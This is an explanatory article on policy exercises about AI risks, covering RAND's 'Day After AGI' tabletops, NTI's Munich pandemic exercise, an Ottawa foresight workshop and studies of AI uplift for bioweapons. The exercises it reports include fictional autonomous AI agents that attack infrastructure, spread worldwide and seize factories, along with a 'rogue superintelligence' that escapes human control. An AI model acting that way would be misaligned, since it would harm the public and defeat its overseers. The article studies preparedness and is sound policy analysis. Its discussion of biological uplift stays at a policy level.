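# Government scenario exercises on AI-enabled biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous escalation

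## What a scenario exercise is and how one is run

In a scenario exercise, a group of officials or experts rehearses its response to a fictional crisis. Organisers describe the crisis, the group works out what it would do, and notetakers record the decisions, the disagreements and the questions nobody could answer. Governments have long rehearsed wars, epidemics and natural disasters in this way. More recently, research institutes and some governments have run exercises on artificial intelligence (AI), in which an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out or assists a cyberattack, or escalates a conflict further than anyone intended.

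Most public information about these AI exercises comes from research institutes, chiefly RAND, a US nonprofit that studies security and public policy. The institutes recruit serving and former officials as players, usually alongside analysts. Governments publish little about the exercises they run for themselves. Even if the scenario is the same, a think tank's exercise with a few former officials is a different kind of evidence from an exercise a cabinet office runs for its own staff.

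### Kinds of exercise

The vocabulary is loose, and RAND itself has called the same series both "exercises" and "games". Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

In scenario planning, participants compare several possible futures and ask which policies would work across them. They usually play no roles and face no opponent. *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-First-Century Military Strategist* describes a ten-hour guided version for military planners that fits into a working day or a day and a half.

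A tabletop exercise puts participants inside a single crisis. They play their own jobs or assigned roles and talk through their response, without moving real forces or switching off real systems. In each turn, they receive a situation, discuss it and decide what to do. During play, the organisers may add an inject, a new piece of information meant to change the situation. In corporate tabletops, injects can range from a chief information officer stuck in a lift to a cyberattack during a natural disaster, according to a consultant to energy companies who spoke to the trade journalist Hurley.

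A wargame adds an opponent, so the outcome depends on the moves that two or more sides choose. Deciding what each move brings about is called adjudication, and it may rest on an umpire's judgement or on written rules. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the word "game" more broadly. According to its training page *Exercise Descriptions*, designers can script the consequences of players' actions beforehand or decide them during play.

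In a live cyber drill, technical staff defend working computer systems, or copies of them, against a staged attack. Such drills fall under FEMA's wider category of "operations-based" exercises, in which people take real action in response to the scenario, such as opening communications or mobilising staff.

| Kind | What goes in | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | Several futures, often years ahead | Compare them and look for policies that suit more than one | Risks and policy options for each future |
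| Tabletop exercise | One crisis, in turns | Discuss and recommend, in real or assigned roles | A record of decisions, gaps and disagreements |
| Wargame | A starting position, opposing sides and a method of adjudication | Make moves against each other | A sequence of moves and the outcome they produced |
| Live cyber drill | Working or replica systems and a staged attack | Detect, contain and repair | Observed performance, including what staff missed |

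Organisers normally write an after-action report, which records what the players did and what the organisers conclude from it. How much a reader can learn from the report depends on the kind of exercise. A tabletop can reveal that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to shut down a data centre. Testing whether the shutdown would work requires a drill, and exploring how an adversary would respond requires a wargame. Even in a wargame, a colleague of the other players usually plays the adversary.

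### The threats officials rehearse

The biological fear concerns uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with other available means. If a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, could guide a user through the design of a dangerous pathogen, more people would be able to start an epidemic, and some might do it by mistake. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario built on that possibility. Players face a global pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

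In the cyber scenarios, AI lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, built theirs around FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that a government has publicly backed and criminals then exploit for cyberattacks. Designers often make attribution hard, leaving players unable to establish who or what caused the attack. They can also include an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw or control once its developer has published its parameters.

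Autonomous escalation covers crises that no person chose. Some scenarios involve AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human input. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct or stop such a system. In other scenarios, armed forces hand decisions to AI and cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe through acts that affect the other side in ways nobody intended. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota use "hyperwar" for a war that AI enables or triggers. They recommend limiting AI in key military decisions to make sudden or unintended escalation less likely.

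No government has yet handled any of these crises at the scale the scenarios imagine, so officials cannot study past cases as they can when planning for floods. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for using games instead. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, although definitions are disputed. The paper argues that AGI's effects could be very large, but nobody knows what form they would take, so governments are unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Governments will more probably make policy in response to particular incidents. They can still write contingency plans for such incidents, and games help with this because they suit problems whose important factors, and the relations between them, people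 do not yet understand.

The argument is reasonable, but it covers only how people respond. In the RAND format, no AI system takes part, and the exercise does not test whether the attack in the scenario is technically possible. The organisers learn how informed people reason about such an attack when it is described to them. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness", which fairly describes what the method can offer.

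### Inside RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI runs the largest series with a public record. Smith and colleagues describe each exercise as a two-hour tabletop for 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. The designers kept the format light so that they could repeat one scenario with many different groups. They reasoned that, with so much unknown about AGI, people with different experience would notice different things.

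In the usual version, the players form a Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main security departments decide what to advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests and responsibilities of one post, but only in what RAND calls "light roleplay", so someone playing the Secretary of State, for example, does not have to imitate any past or present holder of the office.

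The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. The designers chose a short interval because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to know what a crisis might look like soon. Players must assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are the same as today, except where the scenario changes them. RAND set the Robot Insurgency scenario even closer to the present, in late 2025 or early 2026, and ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025.

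At the start of the first of that scenario's two turns, a subject-matter expert briefs the committee on a large cyberattack that has struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players may question the expert about the facts. The facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and the consequences of each.

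The second turn opens one week later in the story. The expert returns and confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun to seize factories, and their motives are unknown. The committee must advise the president again. RAND's second turns usually make the crisis worse, though some only push it in an unexpected direction. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first response given what they now know. In some runs the players also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done to prevent or soften it.

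Throughout the two hours, a notetaker sorts the discussion under three headings. A "key issue" is a judgement that the players' advice depended on, such as who launched the attack. A "capability" is something they wished the government had, such as a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down all of them. A "playbook" is a plan written in advance that says who does what in a particular kind of crisis, such as who informs the public. The notetaker also records issues and needs that the players only implied, so the notes are partly interpretation. RAND analysts who watched the runs then compare the notes from different groups and write the after-action report. They treat each key issue as a question for agencies to study before a real crisis, and the capabilities and playbooks as candidates for further research and investment.

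By October 2025, Girven reported, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 27 player hours a run, or 13 to 14 people for two hours, which fits the stated format. On a later, undated page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND claims "hundreds of immersive simulations" but gives no breakdown by scenario or format, so the October figure is more useful. The published accounts cover part of the series. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. The Robot Insurgency account covers four, and Shenk and colleagues cover ten, with 119 participants.

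The method is much older than its application to AI. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, used it for the US Air Force to examine nuclear proliferation after the Cold War. Teams had to work out a policy response to scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, its allies or non-aligned countries. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, later applied the method to attacks on computer networks, which were then about as unfamiliar to senior officials as AI agents are now. RAND ran this exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it as it went. The players came from the national security community and the telecommunications and information systems industries, and the scenario was a conflict between Iran and the United States around the year 2000.

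Players in the older exercises dealt with the day of the crisis, then with the day after, and finally returned to "the day before" to choose measures that might avert it. The AGI series keeps the first two steps as its turns and makes the third optional, presumably to fit the exercise into two hours. Groups that skip the third step miss the shift from reacting to an emergency to deciding what to do in the present.

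Molander and colleagues also noticed that the longer players spent on the subject, the more hard, unsolved problems they saw, and admitted that the same had happened to them. They counted teaching busy policymakers among the method's advantages. But this also means that the session partly shapes the opinions players hold at the end of it.

Shamir and colleagues have since run the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a joint programme of RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. At each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet, which suits European governments better than an American security committee would.

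### The civil exercise cycle

RAND's exercises end with a published account, whereas in American emergency management an exercise is one stage in a longer cycle. FEMA sets out the principles and procedures for that cycle in the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). According to CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*, HSEEP recognises seven types of exercise. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based, while drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based.

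FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020) starts the exercise cycle with engaging senior leaders, choosing preparedness priorities and holding a planning workshop, well before anyone writes a scenario. Exercise managers then design the exercise, run it, evaluate it and plan improvements, a sequence that HSToday's *FEMA Releases 2020 Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Doctrine* also describes. Evaluators check play against objectives the organisers set beforehand, and record strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions in a joint After-Action Report and Improvement Plan. According to FEMA, the participating organisations are then supposed to carry out the corrections.

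Good objectives are narrow. The head of wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen told Hurley that he first asks a client why it wants an exercise at all. Another practitioner called exercises without a clear purpose "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". For a technical team, the objective might be to practise the documented procedures and note every point at which people improvise. For executives, it might be to decide whether to pay a ransom.

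By that standard, the AGI exercises look unfinished. A hospital that rehearses a power failure already has a plan, and its evaluators can see whether the staff followed it. No plan for runaway AI agents existed for RAND's players to test, so the exercise produced a list of plans to write. Nobody is responsible for making the corrections, either. The hospital's managers must fix what went wrong in their own building, whereas RAND's players go back to a dozen different employers, none of whom commissioned the list. Smith and colleagues propose to close part of the gap in later runs by giving players a draft playbook to criticise, or by letting them attribute the attack quickly and observing whether that helps. Unlike a list of proposals, such runs could show that a remedy does not work.

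### A full day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, jointly organised a full-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper beforehand and worked partly in breakout groups. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, led two of the groups.

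This was scenario planning rather than a crisis tabletop: the participants considered five ways in which AI might develop by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain how the organisers arrived at the five. They took three uncertainties:

- how fast AI capabilities grow, in five steps from a stall to an "exponential" rise
- whether people can reliably control the systems, yes or no
- how many developers stand at the frontier: many, two or a single one

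This gives 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), and the organisers chose among them by stated rules. They favoured extreme futures as more challenging and more neglected. They did not use AGI as an end point because they expect it to lead almost immediately to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. For weaker AI, they kept only the controllable versions. Although they think controllable ASI is highly unlikely on a short timetable, they included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

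The five remaining scenarios were AI progress stalling at roughly today's level, a "precarious precipice" of advanced AI short of AGI, two or more controllable superintelligences, a single controllable superintelligence, and a rogue superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota then sort policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most or all of these futures, and "necessary bets", which matter in one. Protecting digital systems against attack is a no-regrets action. One necessary bet is the ability to prevent anyone anywhere from creating superintelligence until there is good evidence that people can control it. They argue for starting on both kinds of policy, rather than only preparing the necessary bets, because the situation could change quickly.

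The long central part of their account, which appeared in 2026, adapts the paper that participants received before they arrived. The executive summary draws on both the day's discussion and background literature. The scenarios therefore came from the organisers and were not conclusions that the 30 participants reached.

### What the designers settle beforehand

Every exercise has to assume something about what AI can do, and that assumption may determine the conclusion. In their rogue scenario, Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that once an uncontrollable superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is most likely too late to stop it. It follows that prevention has to come before response, which leaves participants little to discover on that point. The same is true of the workshop's main message, that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within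 five years. The organisers had chosen extreme futures because they thought governments neglected them. A scenario is meant to explore what would follow if something occurred, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota defend the choice by arguing that even a five percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would oblige governments to have plans. That may well be right, but the argument depends on probabilities and stakes, and a day of discussion among 30 people does not make it stronger.

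RAND's Robot Insurgency has a milder form of the problem. By the second turn, the agents have spread through the world's digital infrastructure. Many players judged that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, so they stressed preparation. Smith and colleagues attribute that judgement to how far the agents had spread in the scenario. The committee would have had a different discussion if the designers had confined the agents to three data centres.

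Who is invited also matters. Across the four runs, RAND filled 17 seats with current and former officials and 33 with analysts from RAND and other institutions. Eleven of the officials were in one run that had no analysts. Another run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. RAND's statements about what participants "in all exercises" wanted therefore combine the views of very different groups.

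The way RAND recruited participants may also have shaped the opinions in the room. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then for agencies with security duties that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts. Such referrals tend to reach people who already take the subject seriously, and they can miss a department. Smith and colleagues name War, State, Treasury, Commerce and the intelligence community, but not the Department of Homeland Security, even though the players relied on that department's list of critical sectors when they needed to know which infrastructure to protect.

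Designers influence a scenario exercise most through the second turn. In Robot Insurgency they withheld the culprit's identity throughout the first turn, and attribution emerged as the players' most pressing need. That finding partly reflects the design, since the designers had decided that players would spend the first hour on the question. But the players worked out for themselves how far their options conflicted, because responding to a Chinese attack would have wrecked the cooperation with China needed against a rogue AI. In the European exercises, the first turn left the cabinet with some leverage over FlowGPT's developer. The second removed that leverage by introducing an open-weight competitor with equal capabilities and few safety constraints. This twist is a good way to test which measures still work once such a model arrives, but it also means that a cabinet that had handled the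 developer well would have faced the same second turn as one that had handled it badly.

Smaller choices have the same effect. The designers write the courses of action that the fictional staffs present, and in the Robot Insurgency runs they adjusted these between sessions to sharpen the discussion. The notetaker's headings cover what players wanted to know, have and plan, but not what they would give up in return. Sponsors can also limit the scope. In 1995 the Pentagon asked RAND to avoid America's own offensive capabilities as far as possible, so the findings dealt only with defence. RAND's team had considered four scenarios for that exercise, including a Chinese operation against Taiwan and a second Mexican revolution, and chose the Persian Gulf largely because senior players would find it credible.

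### What stays secret

Organisers almost never name the participants. Smith and colleagues give only head counts and the officials' agencies and general seniority. The Ottawa workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. This helps people speak more freely, but outsiders cannot tell whether a recommendation came from an intelligence officer or from someone whose company would profit from it.

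Another reason for governments to keep quiet about their own exercises is that an honest after-action report lists weaknesses an adversary could exploit. Institutes are more open about their funding. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency work from its own operating income and from gifts, and it names the donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. Several of these donors have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings.

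The material given to players is also hard to find. For Robot Insurgency, only a summary of the scenario is public, not the intelligence reports or the menu of options from which the players chose. One exception is a brief for a US–China crisis simulation from the Hoover Institution (2023), a policy institute at Stanford University. It builds its crisis from small, dated events. In it, new weapons for Taiwan will require up to 1,000 American military advisers and trainers on the island. The US Secretary of State meets Taiwan's foreign minister on the margins of a United Nations conference, and an article in the *People's Daily* calls the meeting a "blatant act of hostility". In June 2026, Chinese forces begin large joint exercises around Taiwan. The file is marked "player version", which suggests that the people running the game had a different one.

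## Exercises on AI-enabled biological weapons

In February 2025 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran a tabletop exercise on a fictional pandemic with the Munich Security Conference, a leading forum for debate on international security. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) is an unusually open record of the exercise, naming every player and printing the epidemiological model behind the scenario. RAND kept the players anonymous in its Viral Uplift exercise, which had far more of them. Both exercises assume that AI would give someone substantial help in making a biological weapon. Researchers have tested that assumption several times since 2024, with mixed results.

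### The Munich pandemic

Fourteen people took part under co-chairs Ernest Moniz, who heads NTI, and Wolfgang Ischinger, a retired German ambassador. The players included the chair of an international vaccine coalition, a Harvard professor of government, a terrorism specialist, two senior figures from the synthetic DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and two people from Chinese institutions. Judging by the posts NTI lists, only one was a serving official, the colonel who directs the German armed forces' microbiology institute, although several others had held senior government jobs. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what experts close to government think than of what a government would do.

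The scenario is set in a fictional country, Ankovia, and has three turns, which NTI calls moves. In the first, set on 15 July 2026, doctors have found an unusual enterovirus in several Ankovian cities at once, and it has spread to 12 other countries, with 54,712 cases and 821 deaths. Early research suggests that someone engineered it. By the second move, on 12 August, there are 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has declared a pandemic emergency. Investigators have also identified the attackers as KILL-9, an extremist group that posed as a biotechnology startup to buy what it needed. The group used biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and propose new molecules or predict how they will behave. Its members expected to wait out the pandemic in a self-sufficient rural compound.

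The third move is set a year later, on 14 August 2027. The world has recorded more than 856 million cases and 60 million deaths, and distribution of the first vaccine is just beginning. The players now act as an international commission of inquiry that must recommend how to prevent this from happening again.

The players could not change these numbers. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte had produced them with a model based mainly on earlier outbreaks of a related natural virus and on COVID-19. At the start, each patient infects 2.4 others on average. From day 30, masks and distancing cut that by 40 percent, to about 1.4, so the outbreak grows more slowly. No vaccine exists until day 400. The organisers assumed the rate of severe illness, which largely determines the death toll. By the time the players sit as a commission, the response has failed and they can discuss only prevention. This suits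 NTI's purpose, but the exercise therefore offers little guidance on how a cabinet should manage such an outbreak.

The death toll in the Munich scenario is plausible, because a natural pandemic has already killed people on that scale. On a podcast from RAND (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who heads the institute's work on AI and biology, put confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million and deaths from the 1918 influenza at 50 to 100 million.

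AI's role in the Munich scenario is less clear, because most of the plot would work without the design tools. KILL-9 is rich, and its members include trained microbiologists and virologists, so AI gives better tools to people who already have the skills. Clade X, an exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran in 2018, had much the same plot without AI. In that exercise, a fringe group's own scientists engineer and release a virus that kills 150 million people within a year, 15 million of them in the United States, according to PreventionWeb.

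The players nevertheless spent much of their time on less skilled attackers. They discussed al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, both of which tried to develop biological weapons. They thought such groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because police and intelligence services intervened first. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, might supply some of the missing expertise. That worry is reasonable, but the scenario did not cover it.

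### What the Munich players wanted

The players found the scenario plausible, and none favoured waiting to see how the technology develops. They agreed that the Biological Weapons Convention (the treaty that bans such weapons) and the WHO lack the expertise and speed to deal with AI, but they had little interest in new treaties or institutions. They preferred to strengthen existing ones and add an official international forum where governments and scientists could assess particular threats and agree on "red lines", levels of AI capability that should trigger immediate intervention.

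They disagreed about how far the barriers have fallen. Some expected that a user would soon be able to state a goal to a language model, which would control design tools and robotic laboratories with little human involvement. Others replied that an attacker still needs physical materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a job and find hard to put into words. Both sides broadly agreed that for now only technically sophisticated groups could do what KILL-9 did.

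The players also disagreed about how AI would affect states. One argued that governments seldom lack the expertise to make a biological weapon and so have less need of AI. Others thought AI would still make a state's weapons more effective, and that outsiders could prevent this only by influencing what the state wants. Another suggested that AI may help non-state groups mostly with attack and states mostly with defence, because governments can use it to monitor disease and develop vaccines. If so, the number of possible attackers would grow, and rich countries would become better protected while poorer countries might not.

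As members of the commission, the players assessed six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools. They considered how well each would work, how feasible it was and how much useful science it would obstruct.

| Measure | Players' view | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access: users must show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks for riskier tools | The most promising; moderately to highly effective, and feasible | Could shut out researchers in some regions |
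| Incentives, such as grants that require biosecurity measures | Broad support, especially within one country | Governments have less leverage abroad |
| Screening built into the tools, which blocks or flags dangerous designs | Medium to high effectiveness, medium feasibility | The technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to introduce | May not stop a determined attacker |
| Penalties and sanctions | Sharply divided | Countries may never agree on enforcement |
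| Controls on the data that developers use for training | Low feasibility; most would reject them or explore them only narrowly | Much of the data is already public |

The low rating for data controls deserves some caution. According to Severance and colleagues, the players said little about private data or data not yet produced, which governments could still restrict. Guerra has since taken a more favourable view of data controls, telling Axios that legitimate scientists should be the ones with access to the datasets most open to misuse (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

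The choice of players may have affected other results. Several of them cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation because its companies had voluntarily begun screening customers and orders. Two of the fourteen players worked for one of those companies. The example may still be a good one, since a manufacturer whose product ended up in a weapon would face lawsuits and a ruined reputation, though an academic who publishes a free design tool has much less to lose. The players did recognize that academic habits of open publication could hinder self-regulation. They also broadly agreed that developers should lead in setting norms for biological AI, but none of them came from a developer of frontier models.

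NTI's staff and consultants wrote the four recommendations, which the players did not have to endorse. The first is for governments, industry and philanthropies to fund research on safeguards, including managed access and built-in screening, and to look two to five years ahead for new dangers. The second is for more countries to set up AI safety or security institutes with biological expertise, which would test the safeguards that companies propose. The third is a global platform for agreeing on good practice, and the fourth is wider use of AI in detecting outbreaks, developing vaccines and finding weapons programmes. NTI suggests building the platform on the AIxBio Global Forum, which it founded. That may be the quickest route, but a nonprofit's forum cannot commit governments, and the players had asked for an official forum.

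### Four disputes in Viral Uplift

RAND used its Day After format for Viral Uplift, with about 12 players in each run. Players in the Munich exercise look back on an attack whose culprits are known, while in Viral Uplift the accidental pandemic is still spreading, and the players' committee has to deal with it and a race for similar weapons at the same time.

Shenk and colleagues found that how players assessed the threat and which policies they recommended consistently depended on their views on four issues.

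If AI is a force multiplier, it helps people who could already make biological weapons to do so faster or better, and governments would need more of the defences they have. If it is a game changer, it gives the ability to people who never had it, and governments can no longer rely on their old assumptions about whom to watch. Which of these AI is may depend on the actor. The same model could save time in a state laboratory and make a serious attempt possible for a small group. The scenario is closer to the second view, because an AI system has already generated a pandemic virus when play begins, so players who doubt that AI could do this have to dispute the premise.

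**Restricting models or pursuing actors.** A few companies develop the most capable models, so restricting those models can hinder many possible attackers at once, including those unknown to intelligence services. But it also affects every legitimate biologist, and it does nothing about a state with its own models or a group with a copy of an open-weight one. Pursuing particular groups avoids restricting scientists, but the authorities must know whom to pursue. A strategy that RAND (2026) published in August, four months after Viral Uplift, nearly settles the dispute by distinguishing between types of attacker. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can work around such barriers, and is more likely to be discouraged by a higher cost of attacking or a greater chance of getting caught. On that reasoning, the Viral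 Uplift committee needed both policies but should have put more weight on pursuing actors, because it already faced states and organised groups in a race.

**Thresholds for escalation and deterrence.** The committee has to consider what another country would have to do before the United States retaliated, and how to make that known. A threat of punishment works on people who are deciding whether to attack, but those who let the virus escape by accident made no such decision. If Washington excuses every accident, though, a state that releases a virus on purpose will call it an accident. Because of the race for weapons, the committee must also decide whether trying to acquire such a virus is enough to justify force.

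Deterrence by punishment also depends on attribution, but players in an earlier NTI exercise disagreed over how much attention and money to spend on finding the perpetrators. The threat of punishment may not deter some attackers, such as KILL-9, which had apocalyptic aims and a plan to survive. Making an attack likely to fail may discourage such a group more effectively. Severance and colleagues argue that faster vaccines and treatments would make biological weapons less appealing for this reason.

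**Security versus scientific and commercial progress.** A model that helps an attacker with biology will usually help a drug company too, so restricting it can also hold back useful research. Developers already face this trade-off. In August 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company acknowledged the danger in the same blog post. It does not offer protein design and other biological research functions for general use in its most capable model, so some legitimate researchers have to obtain special access or go without. The Munich players worried most about researchers in poorer countries, who would lose out first if access depended on an institution's reputation. They also warned that a hasty restriction could create a false sense of security.

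### Why surveillance came first

RAND's players wanted several new capabilities, including better intelligence and counterintelligence and a way to monitor the spread of AI-enabled weapons. They ranked biological surveillance and early warning highest, perhaps because players on either side of the four disputes could support them. Players can want to know quickly that an unfamiliar virus is spreading whether they think AI changes everything or very little, and even if they disagree about restricting models or when to retaliate. Surveillance also obstructs hardly any research and works for accidents as well as attacks.

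Participants in a roundtable, which had no roles or scenario, made a similar argument explicitly. On 12 June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought together more than 50 experts. Congressional staff and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology attended. According to the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), the experts favoured defences at several points: at the AI model, at the companies that supply biological materials and services, and in the detection of and response to outbreaks. Some called anomaly detection a "no-regret" investment because it reduces the damage in many scenarios.

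A roundtable and a game led to the same priority, which is mildly reassuring. But both drew on American officials and specialists in the same field, who may have favored that priority beforehand, so the two are not independent tests.

Surveillance also has a poor record in one prominent case, the US government's BioWatch programme, which tries to detect biological agents soon after their release in cities. It has struggled with false alarms, often from harmless, naturally occurring microbes. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these alarms undermined trust in the system and made a rapid response harder. A request for better surveillance should therefore specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and a rule for what happens after a positive result. Players in a two-hour discussion can easily leave both out.

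Early warning also helps little unless it allows an effective response. The Munich model illustrates this, though NTI did not build it to test the point. In the model, no vaccine is available until day 400, and each patient infects 1.4 others even with control measures in place, so detecting the outbreak a week sooner would delay the catastrophe but not prevent it. The extra week would help much more if it brought the vaccine forward, or if an early lockdown could reduce infections per patient to below one. In NTI's scenario, vaccine development took more than a year even with AI speeding it up.

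Even responders who act promptly have to compete for resources. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes an exercise in which adversaries attack airports in several American cities while a biological incident is emerging. The teams could not handle military logistics first and public health afterwards, because both needed the same resources, legal authorities and decision-makers. The biological incident also exposed gaps between the civilian and military sides that nobody had examined. These problems would be the same if AI had nothing to do with the outbreak, and tabletop exercises that concentrate on AI policy tend to overlook them.

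Disease surveillance can detect an attack only after a pathogen has been released. To spot attackers earlier, RAND's August strategy calls for systems that connect small signs that look harmless on their own, such as an odd purchase and a suspicious use of an AI model. No single company, agency or country holds all this information, so someone would have to build a shared system and decide who may see the data.

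### How much AI adds

In both scenarios, AI helps create a pandemic virus. Whether it could do so in reality depends on several empirical questions. Guerra distinguishes uplift from circumvention, in which AI helps someone get past the controls on materials, and from novelty, the design of agents that do not occur in nature. Evidence about one of these risks may not apply to the others.

The earliest of the well-known tests examined whether language models help people plan attacks. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play malign non-state actors and plan a biological attack in a realistic scenario, some with a language model and some without. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality. This was a useful finding about the models of the time, but it is now out of date. A participant at the June 2025 roundtable complained that the research then shaping policy was published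 in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022.

More recent planning tests suggest that AI does help. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, 2026) refers to controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. It adds that this change came within months, over successive generations of models. A better plan does bring an attack closer, but these trials tested written plans, while the players in Munich who doubted uplift were talking about laboratory work.

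A randomised trial reported in February 2026 addressed that doubt. The trial had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, some with AI and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the other group. The groups were about equal in size, so that is roughly four people in the AI group and five in the other. Most novices failed with or without AI. But with so few successes, the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. The result is evidence against the claim that chatbots already make novices dangerous, but a moderate effect, or a larger one from later models, remains possible.

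Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that hands-on skill is as strong a barrier as such results suggest. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb and earlier efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. They infer that much of what a determined person needs can be put into words, and that language models can provide it.

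The example shows that a motivated amateur can succeed at difficult technical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, because making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus, and weaker still about how much language models help, because the bomber succeeded without one. But it does show a limit of the February trial, because recruits in a study may give up when an experiment fails, whereas someone with a cause may keep trying for years. An average over 153 novices could hide the results of the few persistent people who matter most.

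The evidence on novelty has advanced faster. In 2026, *Science* published work in which researchers used AI models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. On RAND's podcast, the presenter Deanna Lee called the result a warning sign about the risks of AI. It shows that AI can design a working virus, which makes the premise of Viral Uplift less far-fetched than it would have seemed a few years earlier. But specialists did the work in a well-equipped laboratory, so it is better evidence of what a group like KILL-9 might do than of what a beginner with a chatbot might do. The step from a virus that infects bacteria to one that spreads among people could also be a long one.

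Developers also test their own models. In their foreword to the Munich report, Moniz and Ischinger write that Anthropic found its latest model at the time could help someone with a basic technical background develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A company has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate such a finding, because it obliges the company to restrict its own product. But a developer's warning that a model could help is a weaker claim than a measured increase in what people achieve with it. The restrictions that Axios reported in August 2026 don't provide that measurement, though they show how seriously Anthropic takes the risk.

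The roundtable's participants advised against overconfidence in either direction, and the evidence supports that advice. AI can now improve what people with modest training write down, and it has extended what specialists can design. Nobody has shown that it enables a novice to complete the laboratory work. The Munich scenario fits this evidence better than the other scenario does, because its attackers were already skilled.

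### What players should ask for if uplift is low or high

The expected harm from deliberate attacks is roughly N × p × D, where N is the number of serious attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage a successful attack does. Uplift from AI might encourage more people to try, help more of them succeed, or make the resulting virus worse. The factors are not fully independent, since a more capable attacker may also do more damage, but each safeguard works mainly on one or two of them. Restrictions on models and materials lower N and p, the prospect of getting caught lowers N, and surveillance, vaccines and hospital capacity lower D.

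If uplift is low, restricting models achieves little, because they add little to p, and it still hinders medical research. Players should instead focus on the physical materials that every attacker needs, ordinary counterterrorism, and public health. Surveillance is useful even if uplift is zero, because natural pandemics will continue. This is the best argument for the ranking in Viral Uplift, and it holds even if the scenario is unrealistic.

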